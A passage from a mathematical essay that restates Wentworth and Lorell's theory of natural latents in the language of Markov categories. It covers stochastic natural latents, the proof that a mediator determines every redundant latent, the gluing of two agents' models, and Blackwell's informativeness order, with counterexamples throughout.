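Redundancy rules out a latent that includes a coin flip independent of the observables. A weaker condition, which allows such a latent, requires only that Λ ⊥ X2 | X1 and Λ ⊥ X1 | X2, so once we know one observable, the other doesn't help predict the latent any further. A mediator that satisfies this condition is a *stochastic natural latent*.

In the crates example, S together with an idle coin qualifies. Neither label reveals the coin, but after seeing one label we learn nothing more about the latent from the other. Bob's latent, the whole first label, doesn't qualify, because only the first label reveals N1.

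If the category has conditionals, every redundant latent satisfies the weaker condition. Suppose f: X1 → Λ is almost surely deterministic. Given a pair (X1, Λ), reading off Λ and recomputing it from X1 are then almost surely equal operations. By causality, they remain so when we also observe X2. Keeping the recomputed value and discarding the original gives

P(x1, λ, x2) = P(x1, x2) f(λ|x1).

Causality is enough for this formula. To write it as Λ ⊥ X2 | X1, we also need an arrow from X1 to X2, which conditionals provide.

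The weaker condition is the assumption of a fifth rule, *intersection*: if X ⊥ Y | W, Z and X ⊥ Z | W, Y, then X ⊥ Y, Z | W. With X = Λ, Y = X1, Z = X2 and W constant, intersection would make Λ independent of the two observables together.

Intersection doesn't follow from the semigraphoid laws. FinStoch satisfies all four, but intersection fails there for three copies of one coin toss. Given any one copy, the other two are fixed and therefore independent, but no copy is independent of the other two together.

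Intersection does hold when every pair of observable values has positive probability. Let a(λ|x1) and b(λ|x2) be the conditionals of Λ given each observable. The two conditions on Λ give

P(x1, x2) a(λ|x1) = P(x1, x2) b(λ|x2).

If P(x1, x2) is never 0, we can cancel it, so a(λ|x1) = b(λ|x2) for every x1 and x2. The left side doesn't depend on x2 and the right side doesn't depend on x1, so their common value depends only on λ. Λ is therefore independent of the pair of observables.

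If Λ also mediates, contraction combines X2 ⊥ Λ with X2 ⊥ X1 | Λ to give X2 ⊥ (Λ, X1), and decomposition then gives X2 ⊥ X1. So when all pairs have positive probability, an exact stochastic natural latent exists only if the observables are independent, and the latent then carries no information about them.

This excludes many ordinary examples:

- If the printer gets the second crate's letter wrong one time in ten, each of the 16 pairs of labels has probability 0.1125 or 0.0125. Allowing randomness in the latent therefore doesn't restore an exact natural latent.
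- If a die's bias is unknown and could be anything, any results in the first 500 rolls can occur with any results in the next 500. The bias explains why the batches are related, but it cannot be an exact stochastic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell treat it as an approximate natural latent.
- In Gauss, two test scores with a correlation strictly between 0 and 1 have no exact stochastic natural latent either, since any pair of scores is possible.

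The problem does not arise with the original crates because labels with different letters never occur together. The equation a(λ|x1) = b(λ|x2) holds only for labels with the same letter, so Λ can still depend on the letter.

A general Markov category has no numerical probabilities, so in place of positivity we assume that any two arrows that are almost surely equal for the joint state of the observables are also almost surely equal for the product of its marginals. In FinStoch, this means that any two values that are possible separately are also possible together. We can then treat the observables as independent in the equation for a and b. Discarding X2 shows that a is almost surely constant, so Λ ⊥ X1, and contraction gives Λ ⊥ X1, X2. This proof works in every Markov category.

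Sargsyan (2026), who checked laws of conditional independence with the proof assistant Cubical Agda, avoids positivity in another way. To prove that X doesn't depend on Y or Z, the user supplies one arrow that ignores Y and another that ignores Z. Both must agree with the full conditional of X at every value, including values with probability 0. Fixing one value of Z then shows that X depends on neither. Sargsyan assumes that the conditionals agree everywhere, whereas the usual proof uses positivity to ensure this.

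### Rules for whole networks

Wentworth and Lorell prove their theorems by rewriting whole networks. A distribution fits a network if it equals the product of each variable's conditional distribution given its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it.

Their "Frankenstein rule" splices networks together. If a distribution fits two networks, and a single ordering of the variables puts parents before children in both, then the distribution also fits any network that takes each variable's incoming arrows from one of the two. Lorxus expected to have to assume this kind of rule in a categorical setting, but the exact version follows from the definition of a Markov category. If we discard every variable after the i-th, each network produces the i-th variable by attaching one box to the same state on the earlier variables. We can use either box, so we can build the spliced network one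 variable at a time.

By the "Dangly Bit Lemma", if Y is deterministic given X (Y ← X → Y), we can attach another copy of Y to X in any network that contains X. In a Markov category, the proof is the argument about recomputing Λ from X1, with the rest of the network in place of X2. The exact lemma therefore needs only causality, and it holds in Stoch.

Another of Wentworth and Lorell's rules lets us replace one network by a second if every distribution that fits the first also fits the second. To use it, we need a way to recognise such pairs of networks. The *d-separation* criterion provides one by reading conditional independences off a diagram. In Fritz and Klingler's version, we test whether Z separates X from Y in three steps:

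1. Discard every output other than X, Y and Z, and remove any box whose outputs we have all discarded.
2. Cut the Z wires.
3. Check whether X and Y are still connected.

In the diagram for a mediator, cutting Λ leaves X1 and X2 on separate pieces. Suppose instead that two independent coin tosses feed into a box that reports whether they match. If we discard the report, the box disappears and the coins are no longer connected. If we cut the report's wire, the box stays and keeps them connected. This is correct, because someone who knows whether the coins match can work out either coin from the other. For ordinary networks, Fritz and Klingler prove that their test agrees with the classical one, which has to check every path between the variables for several patterns of arrows.

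They also prove that, in a category with conditionals, any state that fits a diagram displays all the conditional independences that d-separation finds. The converse holds for diagrams in which every wire is an output and no box occurs twice. A state fits such a diagram if each box's outputs are independent, given the box's inputs, of everything not downstream of them. So we can justify replacing one network with another by checking that d-separation in the first gives each of these independences for the second. Only the step from a diagram to its independences uses conditionals. In Stoch, which lacks conditionals, a state that displays the required independences still fits the diagram, but a state can fit without displaying them.

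The criterion can miss independences that come from determinism. The letter S and the mark N1 both feed into the first crate's label, so cutting the label's wire leaves them connected. But the label determines both, so they are independent given the label. Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams express this kind of determinism by repeating a variable. Their rules also track approximation errors, which the categorical criterion doesn't measure.

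Sargsyan's machine-checked proofs cover part of this. They show that finite probability distributions form a Markov category, and that d-separation is sound for every finite network if we set variables from outside. For variables we only observe, the proofs cover only the chain, the fork and the collider, the three basic patterns of arrows among three variables.

The law that Sargsyan calls weak union is also weaker than the usual one. In the code, the joint distribution of X and Y given (Z, W) does not depend on W, so the result is decomposition with an unused input and requires no conditioning. Sargsyan says that Affeldt, Garrigue and Saikawa had already formalised all five laws for finite distributions in the proof assistant Coq, assuming positivity for intersection.

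## A mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell derive their results on translation from one theorem about two latents over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator and R is redundant, then Λ determines R. In the crates example, any latent that makes the two labels independent must determine the letter, because anyone can read the letter off either crate.

We can prove this directly when the variables have finitely many values. Let λ be a value of the mediator that has positive probability. The observables are independent given λ, so any x1 that can occur with λ can occur together with any x2 that can occur with λ. Changing only one of the two values can't change R, because the other value alone determines R. We can get from any pair that can occur with λ to any other by changing x1 and then x2, so all these pairs give the same value of R.

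This argument relies on single values with positive probability. A continuous variable such as a coin's bias has no such values, and an object in a general Markov category need not have individual values. The categorical proof is the same argument written with equations between arrows.

### The proof in four steps

Let m be the joint state of the observables and ψ the state that also includes Bob's mediator Λ. Since Λ mediates, there are arrows g1 and g2 with

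ψ(x1, λ, x2) = φ(λ) g1(x1|λ) g2(x2|λ).

Alice computes her latent R from either observable, using deterministic arrows f1: X1 → R and f2: X2 → R. Because f1 takes only X1 as input, we can compute R within Bob's model too. By the theorem, the arrow h1 = f1∘g1 from Λ to R is almost surely deterministic in a causal Markov category.

1. *The readings agree.* By assumption, f1 and f2 give the same result for almost every pair of observations:

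   m(x1, x2) f1(r|x1) = m(x1, x2) f2(r|x2).

2. *They still agree when we also observe Λ.* By causality,

   ψ(x1, λ, x2) f1(r|x1) = ψ(x1, λ, x2) f2(r|x2).

3. *Two separate arrows produce one copied value.* Take both readings, r from X1 and r′ from X2. By step 2, we can replace the second reading by another reading of X1. Since f1 is deterministic, reading X1 twice is the same as reading it once and copying the result. If we then discard the observables and write h2 for f2∘g2, we get

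   φ(λ) h1(r|λ) h2(r′|λ) = φ(λ) h1(r|λ) [r = r′].

4. *The arrows agree and are deterministic.* Discarding r leaves φ(λ) h2(r′|λ) = φ(λ) h1(r′|λ), so h1 and h2 are almost surely equal. We can therefore replace h2 by h1 in step 3, which gives the definition of an almost surely deterministic arrow.

As a diagram, the equation in step 3 is

```
   R     Λ     R′            R     R′    Λ
   |     |     |             |     |     |
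  [f1]   |    [f2]           +--•--+     |
   |     |     |                |        |
  [g1]   |    [g2]     =       [f1]      |
   |     |     |                |        |
   +-----•-----+               [g1]      |
         |                      |        |
        [φ]                     +----•---+
                                     |
                                    [φ]
```

On the left, R and R′ are independent given Λ, while on the right they are copies of each other. If either were still random given Λ, they would sometimes differ, so Λ must determine both.

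Only step 2 uses an axiom beyond the definition of a Markov category. If the category has conditionals, step 2 is immediate. We can generate Λ from a copy of the observables, and attaching this output to both sides of an equation keeps them equal. Stoch may have no arrow that generates Λ this way, but it is still causal, because restricting to an event about Λ only removes probability, so a difference that had probability 0 still has probability 0.

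Causality allows the arrow that produces the observables to have an input. Since m has none, we need only the special case that Cho and Jacobs called *equality strengthening*. Fritz and colleagues prove that the version of equality strengthening with an input is equivalent to causality.

The theorem also covers a redundant latent whose readings f1 and f2 are only almost surely deterministic. In that case, we use causality once more so that the copying equation for f1 still holds when we observe Λ. With more than two observables, we can discard all but two before starting.

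### The steps on the crates

Suppose Bob's latent combines the letter S with a hint that matches the first crate's mark with probability 0.8. This latent has four equally likely values. Given the value "letter 1, hint 0", the arrow g1 gives the first crate the label (1, 0) with probability 0.8 and (1, 1) with probability 0.2. The arrow g2 gives the second crate each of these labels with probability 1/2.

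Alice reads the letter. For step 1, eight pairs of labels are possible, and her two readings agree on all of them. For step 2, we include Bob's latent, which splits each pair into two cases, one for each hint, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.025. The letters match in all 16 cases. For steps 3 and 4, we follow each route from Bob's latent to the letter. Given "letter 1, hint 0", the first crate shows letter 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the second with probability 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Only the marks on the labels are random given Bob's latent, and Alice ignores the marks. Dropping the hint therefore translates Bob's latent into Alice's.

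A latent that does not mediate satisfies the first two steps but fails the third. One example is the copy of S that is wrong one time in ten. When the copy is 0, Alice's two readings always match, but separate arrows would make them match only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The equation in step 3 therefore fails, and the copy does not determine the letter.

### How the theorem can fail

If we allow negative probabilities, step 2 can fail. Suppose each crate's label is just the letter, and Bob's latent has four values:

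| Value of Λ | Weight | Letters given this value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zero | 1/2 | both 0 |
| one | 1/2 | both 1 |
| plus | 1 | two independent fair coin tosses |
| minus | −1 | two independent fair coin tosses |

The weights add up to 1, and the last two rows cancel. The observables therefore have an ordinary distribution, in which the letters always match and each letter has probability 1/2. Λ mediates, since the letters are independent given each of its values. But when Λ is "plus", each letter still has probability 1/2. Mismatched letters have weight 1/2 together with "plus" and −1/2 together with "minus". These weights cancel when we sum over Λ, so the disagreement between Alice's readings appears only when we include Λ.

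Causality also fails in the category of quasi-Borel spaces, which computer scientists use to model probabilistic programs. These spaces are a variant of measurable spaces that allows random functions and random sets of real numbers. Fritz and colleagues discuss a theorem that if we draw a number from a distribution that gives every single number probability 0, such as a bell curve, the set containing only that number has the same distribution as the empty set. No arrow in the category can test whether a set is empty. We can distinguish the two sets only if we also keep the number, because we can then check whether the set contains it.

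This gives a counterexample. Let Λ be the random number, X1 the set that contains only Λ, and X2 always the empty set. Separate arrows produce X1 and X2 from Λ, so Λ mediates. Without Λ, X1 and X2 jointly have the same distribution as two empty sets, so reading X1 and reading X2 are almost surely equal. But given Λ, the two readings are deterministic and differ, because reading X1 gives the set that contains only Λ and reading X2 gives the empty set.

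Causality is sufficient for the theorem but not always necessary. The finite argument about possible values uses only two facts about probabilities: a sum is 0 only if every term is 0, and a product is 0 only if some factor is 0. For tables whose entries satisfy the second fact, Fritz and colleagues prove that positivity is equivalent to the first fact. Positivity is therefore enough for these tables, including those whose entries are ideals, where causality fails. It is less clear whether positivity is enough in every Markov category, because the finite argument depends on individual values.

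### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent. Because it is redundant, the theorem implies that it is a function of every mediator, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant latent, because as a mediator it determines every redundant latent.

When the observables have finitely many values, the second property gives a test for whether a natural latent exists. A value of X1 is linked to a value of X2 if the two can occur together. These links divide the values into clusters, and either observable alone determines the cluster. Every redundant latent must be constant on each cluster, so the cluster is the largest redundant latent. A natural latent therefore exists exactly when the cluster mediates. The original crates have two clusters, one for each letter. If the printer sometimes gets the second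 crate's letter wrong, there is only one cluster, so no natural latent exists.

Wentworth and Lorell use these two properties to explain why different minds might converge on natural latents. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel should use the smallest variable that is enough for the prediction. A system that has to keep working when individual inputs are unreliable should track information that many inputs share. They present this as an intuition. The theorem doesn't prove it, because it relates a natural latent to other latents without determining which latent a system will learn.

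### What it means for two natural latents to be isomorphic

Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural over the same observables. By the theorem, there are almost surely deterministic arrows h: Λ → Λ′ and k: Λ′ → Λ. Both are conditionals of the joint state of Λ and Λ′, so

φ(λ) h(λ′|λ) = φ′(λ′) k(λ|λ′).

To check that k undoes h, we start from λ, translate it to λ′, and translate that back to a value μ:

φ(λ) h(λ′|λ) k(μ|λ′) = φ′(λ′) k(λ|λ′) k(μ|λ′) = φ′(λ′) k(λ|λ′) [λ = μ].

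The last step holds because k is almost surely deterministic. Discarding λ′ shows that k∘h is almost surely equal to the identity, and the same argument works for h∘k.

In category theory, two objects are isomorphic if arrows lead from each to the other and undo each other exactly. Two natural latents need not be isomorphic in the original category. For example, one agent might record the letter as 0 or 1, while another also allows a 2, which never occurs. These latents match on every value that can occur, but FinStoch has no isomorphism between a two-element set and a three-element set.

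Fritz defines a category that ignores such differences. Its objects are pairs of an object and a state on it. Its arrows carry the source's state to the target's state, and two arrows count as the same if they are almost surely equal. Composition must not depend on which representatives we choose. If g and g′ agree on the values that f produces, then g∘f and g′∘f must agree even when we keep a copy of f's input. This is an instance of causality, with the input as the additional variable. Fritz did not know whether the construction would work without causality, but reports Cho's observation that equality strengthening is enough.

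In Fritz's category, the two-valued and the three-valued record of the letter are isomorphic. Fritz shows that if k∘h is almost surely the identity, then k is almost surely deterministic, provided that positivity also holds up to almost sure equality. Fritz and colleagues later proved that this condition follows from causality. So if the category is causal, its isomorphisms are almost surely deterministic, and "isomorphic" means what Wentworth and Lorell intend, that each latent is a function of the other.

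The theorem provides more than an isomorphism in this category. Two unrelated fair coins are also isomorphic, both through the arrow that returns its input unchanged and through the arrow that swaps heads and tails, but neither arrow predicts the second coin from the first. For natural latents, h also turns the value one agent reads off a crate into the value the other agent reads off the same crate. Only one arrow does this, up to almost sure equality, because h is the conditional of Λ′ given Λ.

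### Why only natural latents translate from every mediator

For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and every other mediator determines it. Wentworth and Lorell let Bob choose X1 as his latent. X1 is a mediator, so it determines Alice's latent. The same is true of X2. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it is also a mediator, it is natural.

The converse can fail in Stoch, even though the theorem holds there, because each observable mediates only if there is a conditional from it to the other. But the converse needs conditionals only for the joint state of the two observables, not for arrows with an input. Fritz notes that such a conditional exists in Stoch whenever the predicted variable takes values in a standard Borel space. The converse therefore holds whenever both observables take values in standard Borel spaces, whatever space the latent takes values in.

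The restriction to two observables also matters. Suppose three letters A, B and C are independent coin tosses, and three crates carry the labels (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C). Each letter appears on two crates, so every mediator must determine all three letters. The triple (A, B, C) is itself a mediator, and hence the smallest one, but it is not redundant because the first crate doesn't reveal C. The only redundant latents are constants, which do not mediate. These crates therefore have no natural latent, even though Alice can recover her latent (A, B, C) from any mediator Bob might choose.

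With n observables, the right condition is that any n − 1 of them determine the latent, which for n = 2 is redundancy. It is necessary because any n − 1 observables together form a mediator, as long as the required conditional exists. To see that it is sufficient for three observables, we apply the theorem three times:

1. Given Bob's latent and X1, the pairs (X1, X2) and (X1, X3) are independent. Each pair determines Alice's latent, so Bob's latent and X1 together determine it.
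2. By the same argument, so do Bob's latent and X2.
3. Given Bob's latent alone, X1 and X2 are independent, so Bob's latent alone determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell state the converse only for two observables, so the crates with three letters do not contradict it. They define redundancy by what each observable determines alone, but they use the weaker condition in an example. They describe the bias of a die as approximately redundant over 1,000 rolls because any 999 rolls give about the same estimate.

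### Comparison with the original proof

With Wentworth and Lorell's rules for networks, the theorem takes three moves. We start with the network for a mediator, X1 ← Λ → X2. The Dangly Bit Lemma lets us attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2, which gives

R ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → R.

Dropping the observables leaves R ← Λ → R, the notation for "R is a function of Λ".

The two proofs have the same structure. Attaching the copies corresponds to steps 1 and 2, and dropping the observables corresponds to steps 3 and 4. The main difference is in what the notation lets us assume. As johnswentworth and Lorell explain when they introduce these rules, a network expresses a property of a joint distribution that we already have. Writing R at both ends therefore means that the two readings are the same variable, even after we add Λ to the network. In the categorical proof, the readings have different names,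 so we have to show that they stay equal.

In the original, this step is implicit in the proof of the Dangly Bit Lemma, which uses an inequality about information where the categorical proof uses causality. Once we know X, other variables can add no more information about R than the uncertainty that remains about it. If X determines R, no uncertainty remains, so they add none.

For finite variables, the categorical proof largely restates the original. The argument about possible values is shorter than either proof, and readers don't need category theory to believe the result. The original also allows for approximation errors, which the categorical equations do not.

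The categorical version has the advantage of separating the two halves of the "if and only if". They rest on different axioms, and in Stoch only one of them holds without further conditions:

| Claim | What it uses | Does it hold in Stoch? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mediator determines every redundant latent | causality, for states only | yes |
| A natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent | the claim above | yes |
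| Two natural latents are isomorphic | the first claim, and causality for Fritz's category | yes |
| Only natural latents translate from every mediator (two observables) | conditionals between the observables | if both observables are standard Borel |

All four claims hold in FinStoch, BorelStoch and Gauss because these categories have conditionals. The first three also carry over to categories without numerical probabilities. Fritz and colleagues prove that tables are causal if their entries come from a bounded distributive lattice. The simplest useful example of such a lattice has just two values, "possible" and "impossible". So even if Alice and Bob know only which labels can occur, Bob's explanation must still contain the letter.

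The closest published work that uses Markov categories is *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025). It defines a causal model as a structure-preserving map from the Markov category generated by a network to another Markov category, and uses this to define when one causal model is an abstraction of another. It does not address which latents two agents must share.

Category theory isn't the only way to extend the theorem. The forum post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces the networks with a short calculation about entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The key fact is that

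H(R|Λ) ≤ H(R|X1) + H(R|X2) + I(X1; X2|Λ).

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains once we know Λ. The first two terms on the right are 0 if R is redundant. The last term is the information that the observables share given Λ, which is 0 if Λ mediates. Unlike the categorical proof, this one also bounds that uncertainty when the terms on the right are small but not 0. Its author grants that the original proof has the advantage of working directly with causal structures.

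The post also gives a version of the argument for readers who are suspicious of giving a model's latents a joint distribution with everything else. This version replaces the random variables with particular values, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost the same steps then show that a short program can compute the redundant latent from the mediator.

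## Comparing latents that belong to different models

In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, each agent's model covers only the observables and that agent's own latent. But the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent applies to variables that have a joint distribution. To use it for two agents, we first have to put both latents into one model.

### Gluing two models along the observables

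Let X = X1 ⊗ X2 be the observables and m their joint state. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. Alice's model is a state α on A ⊗ X and Bob's is a state β on X ⊗ B. A *gluing* is a state γ on A ⊗ X ⊗ B that gives α when we discard B and β when we discard A.

If the category has conditionals, we can always construct one gluing. We draw the observables, copy them, and generate each latent separately:

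```
   A     X     B
   |     |     |
  [p]    |    [q]
   |     |     |
   +-----•-----+
         |
        [m]
```

As a formula,

γ(a, x, b) = m(x) p(a|x) q(b|x),

where p and q are the conditionals of the two latents given the observables. Dawid and Studený introduced this construction as the *conditional product*, and Fritz extended it to Markov categories. Fritz proves that it is the only gluing in which the latents are independent given the observables. The diagram has the same shape as the one for a mediator, except that here the observables mediate between the latents.

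A *coupling* of two states is a joint state whose marginals are those states. Alice's model couples her latent to the observables, and Bob's couples the observables to his latent. If we form the conditional product of the two models and discard the observables, we get a coupling of the two latents. Fritz shows that couplings form a category in which arrows compose this way.

### When only one gluing is possible

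Suppose Alice can compute her latent from the observables with an almost surely deterministic arrow f: X → A. Then there is only one way to glue her model to Bob's. In Alice's model, reading off the latent is the same as recomputing it:

m(x) f(a|x) [a = a′] = m(x) f(a|x) f(a′|x).

By causality, this remains true in any gluing γ, where we also observe Bob's latent:

γ(a, x, b) [a = a′] = γ(a, x, b) f(a′|x).

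Discarding a leaves

γ(a′, x, b) = β(x, b) f(a′|x).

The right side contains only Bob's model and Alice's function, so there is at most one gluing. The right side is itself a valid gluing, so one always exists, even in Stoch, where the conditional q may not exist.

*Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* (Stein, 2025) proves a lemma that gives the same result when the category has conditionals. If two arrows have the same pair of outputs and the same marginals, and one of the marginals is almost surely deterministic, then the arrows are almost surely equal. To apply the lemma, we take the observables as the input and the two latents as the outputs. The lemma uses the axiom of *relative positivity*, a version of positivity that holds up to almost sure equality and follows from causality. We need this version because a model determines f only up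 to almost sure equality.

With negative probabilities, gluings need not be unique. Suppose the observables are constant and each agent's latent is 0 with probability 1. One gluing gives probability 1 to the pair (0, 0). Another is our earlier counterexample to positivity, the table with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), which has the same row and column sums.

### When the models leave the answer open

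Suppose both latents are fair coins unrelated to the observables. Any probability from 0 to 1 that the coins match is consistent with both models. Alice's coin is a function of Bob's exactly when this probability is 0 or 1.

The same thing can happen when the latents do carry information about the observables. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the letter S together with a hint that matches the first crate's mark with probability 0.8. Their models are identical. If the two hints are the same variable, they always agree. In the conditional product, each agent gets a separate hint, so the hints agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Depending on the gluing, this probability can take any value from 0.6 to 1.

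Using the conditional product therefore means assuming that the agents' latents share no source of randomness apart from the observables. Under this assumption, Alice's latent isn't a function of Bob's even though their models are identical.

For variables with finitely many values, the gluing is unique exactly when every possible observation determines at least one of the latents. If both latents are still random given some possible observation x, each has at least two possible values, say a and a′ for Alice's and b and b′ for Bob's. We can then start from the conditional product and move the same small amount of probability from (a, b) to (a, b′) and from (a′, b′) to (a′, b), which changes the gluing but neither model.

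Both halves of Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem fall under the unique case. A natural latent is a function of the observables, so there is only one way to glue Alice's model to Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. For the converse, Bob uses X1 or X2 as the latent, and these are also functions of the observables. The theorem is therefore the same whether Alice asks for a translation in every gluing or only in at least one.

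### Joinings and independent squares

Mathematicians face a similar problem when they combine two dynamical systems, which evolve over time. *Joinings in Markov categories* (Das and Suda, 2026) defines a *joining* as a coupling that stays unchanged when both systems run together. If both systems map onto a third, called a common factor, a joining over that factor is one in which their images in the factor always agree. The systems are *disjoint* over the factor if only one such joining exists.

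If nothing changes over time, we can treat Alice's and Bob's models as two systems and the observables as their common factor. A gluing is then a joining over the observables. By the uniqueness result, the models are disjoint over the observables whenever one agent's latent is a function of the observables.

Adding dynamics can rule out some gluings. Suppose Alice's coin turns over at every step while Bob's stays the same. If the joint distribution must not change over time, then (0, b) and (1, b) must have the same probability for each b. The coins are therefore independent, and the gluing is unique even though neither coin depends on the observables. So if the agents' models describe how their latents evolve, requiring the glued model to be stationary may determine a relation between the latents that would otherwise be undetermined.

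Joinings are usually not unique when the common factor is trivial. Das and Suda state in a lemma that the product is the only joining in this case, but two coins that always match are a counterexample.

Di Meglio, Heunen and colleagues (2025), in *Dagger Categories of Relations*, study squares of deterministic arrows such as this one:

```
  (X1, X2) -----> X2
      |            |
      v            v
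      X1 --------> Z
```

The square commutes if both routes give the same value of Z, in which case Z is redundant. They call a commuting square *independent* if X1 and X2 are independent given Z, so the Z in an independent square is a natural latent. They prove that every independent square is a *pushout*, which means that any other quantity we can compute from each observable is a function of Z in exactly one way. This property makes a natural latent the largest redundant latent, and their proof of it uses only reversible steps like those in Bayes' rule.

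For finite variables, they also give a formula for the joint distribution:

P(x1, x2) = P(x1) P(x2) / P(z) if x1 and x2 give the same z, and 0 otherwise.

In the crates example, each label has probability 1/4 and each letter has probability 1/2, so each pair of labels with matching letters has probability (1/4 × 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/8. The separate distributions of the labels and the rule for reading the letter are enough to recover the agents' joint predictions.

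The analysis also leads to a test for natural latents. One operation keeps the first label and redraws the second from its conditional distribution given the first, and another keeps the second and redraws the first in the same way. For finite variables, a natural latent exists exactly when the order of these operations doesn't matter. With the original crates, either order keeps the letter and gives both crates fresh marks. Suppose instead that the second crate's letter is wrong one time in ten, and that the first crate starts with 0 and the second with 1. If we redraw the second letter and then the first, the second letter is 0 with probability 0.9. In the other order, that probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

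The same example contradicts a theorem by Das and Suda, which implies that any joining makes the two systems independent given their pushout. If that were true, every pair of observables would have a natural latent.

We can also start from the lower right of the square and fill in the upper left corner. Stein shows that the conditional product is the best way to do this. Suppose a larger probability space contains both agents' models, and the latents are independent given the observables. Then exactly one deterministic map from that space to the conditional product preserves both models.

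### Agreeing on the split into observables

Gluing relies on the agents agreeing about the distribution of X. Natural latents also depend on how X splits into X1 and X2, as we saw when we regrouped the crates' symbols.

Suppose X1 and X2 are two records of the same fair coin toss, so X1 = X2. The toss is a natural latent, because either record determines it and nothing random remains once we know it. We can also describe the same data by X1 and X1 xor X2, which is 0 if the records match and 1 if they differ. The second observable is always 0, so the two are independent and the natural latent is a constant. The new pair keeps all the information, since we can recover X2 from it.

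If we ignore the order of the bits and the names of their values, we can split the four possible pairs of bits into two bits in three ways, using any two of X1, X2 and X1 xor X2. Only the split into X1 and X2 has the toss as its natural latent.

In a Markov category, the split is an explicit choice of isomorphism between X and X1 ⊗ X2. Relabelling each observable separately, with an isomorphism of the form u1 ⊗ u2, preserves mediators and redundant latents, but an isomorphism that mixes the observables, such as the one above, may not. The notation shows where the choice enters the definition, but the axioms give no reason to prefer one.

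Different splits can even produce unrelated natural latents. The crates' labels are (S, N1) and (S, N2), so S is the natural latent. But the same data can be split into (N1, S) and (N1, N2). Both observables now contain N1, and S and N2 are independent given N1, so N1 is the natural latent. If Alice uses the first split and Bob the second, they agree on the probability of every outcome, but their natural latents are independent of each other.

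The agents don't need the same split. Suppose Bob divides each of Alice's observables into smaller parts, and all the parts are independent given his latent. Alice's larger observables are then also independent given that latent, so it determines her natural latent. This doesn't work if Bob's split is coarser. If he treats both crates as a single observable, there is no dependence between observables to explain, so even a constant is an acceptable latent.

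### Noisy translation and Blackwell's order

We can also compare latents from separate models without gluing them, if we allow the translation to involve chance. Call A a *noisy function* of B if there is an arrow h: B → A with

m(x) p(a|x) = m(x) Σ_b h(a|b) q(b|x).

In words, if we generate Bob's latent from the observables and then apply h, the result is related to the observables in the same way as Alice's latent is. The equation doesn't involve a joint distribution of A and B, so if both latents are idle coins, each is a noisy function of the other, whether or not the original coins match.

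The statistician David Blackwell used this kind of comparison for experiments. An experiment is an arrow from hypotheses to outcomes, and it is at least as informative as another if adding noise to its outcome reproduces the other. Gonda (2020), in *Blackwell–Sherman–Stein Theorem in Categorical Probability*, gives an example with two medical tests. The table shows the probability of a positive result:

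| | Virus present | Antibodies after the disease | No encounter with the virus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test V | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Test A | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

To turn V into A, we report a positive result as positive with probability 0.8 and a negative result as positive with probability 0.4. For a patient with the virus, the probability of reporting a positive is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. V is therefore at least as informative as A, even though A detects past infections more often.

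We compare latents by treating the possible observations as hypotheses and each latent as the outcome of an experiment. Among the latents that combine S with a hint about the first crate's mark, those with better hints are more informative. For example, a hint that is right with probability 0.9 becomes one that is right with probability 0.8 if we reverse it one time in eight. S with an idle coin, which is equivalent to S alone, is at the bottom of this order, and the whole first label is at the top.

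The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem lets us also check this order by comparing the beliefs that each outcome produces. Suppose the three hypotheses about the patient are equally likely. After a positive result, the probability of the virus is 0.60 for V and about 0.42 for A. After a negative result, it is about 0.07 for V and 0.20 for A. The beliefs after a positive A are a weighted average of the beliefs after V's two results, with weight 2/3 on the positive result and 1/3 on the negative one. For a negative A, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. We can therefore get the beliefs from V by spreading out those from A without changing their average. Gonda calls an arrow that does this a *dilation*.

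Fritz and colleagues prove that the two comparisons are equivalent in any Markov category with conditionals, distribution objects and almost-sure compatibility. FinStoch and Gauss lack distribution objects, but we can compare their latents in BorelStoch. For latents, the beliefs are about the observables, which both agents already understand, so Alice and Bob can compare their latents by reporting the prediction from each value, without first matching their names for the values. For example, the prediction from S = 0 is the average of the predictions from the two first-crate labels with letter 0.

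If Alice only asks for a noisy translation, more latents qualify. Bob may use X1 or X2, so we must be able to generate Alice's latent correctly from either observable alone, using arrows k1: X1 → A and k2: X2 → A. A mediator with this property is a stochastic natural latent.

This condition is also sufficient. Suppose Bob's mediator generates the observables through g1 and g2, so that β(x1, x2, b) = φ(b) g1(x1|b) g2(x2|b). By causality, k1 and k2 still agree when we include Bob's latent:

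β(x1, x2, b) k1(a|x1) = β(x1, x2, b) k2(a|x2).

Let h = k2∘g2. Discarding x2 gives

φ(b) g1(x1|b) k1(a|x1) = φ(b) g1(x1|b) h(a|b).

So we can generate Alice's latent from B with h instead of from X1 with k1. If we now restore x2 using g2 and discard b, we get

m(x1, x2) k1(a|x1) = Σ_b β(x1, x2, b) h(a|b),

which means that A is a noisy function of B. The weaker comparison thus extends the guarantee from natural latents to stochastic natural latents. As in the original theorem, sufficiency uses causality, and necessity uses conditionals between the observables.

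The translation is also weaker. If Alice's latent is S with an idle coin, Bob can recover the letter and toss another coin. The result has the right relation to the crates, but if the two coins are independent, Bob's coin matches Alice's only half the time. A noisy translation preserves how Alice's latent relates to the observables, but it may not reproduce the latent's value on a particular occasion.

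## Sufficient statistics and the smallest mediator

If we toss a coin of unknown bias a hundred times, the number of heads is as useful for estimating the bias as the full list of tosses. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. Bob's latent can also be a summary, since he may use any function of the first observable that mediates. To find the smallest latent of this kind, we can use Fritz's categorical theory of sufficient statistics.

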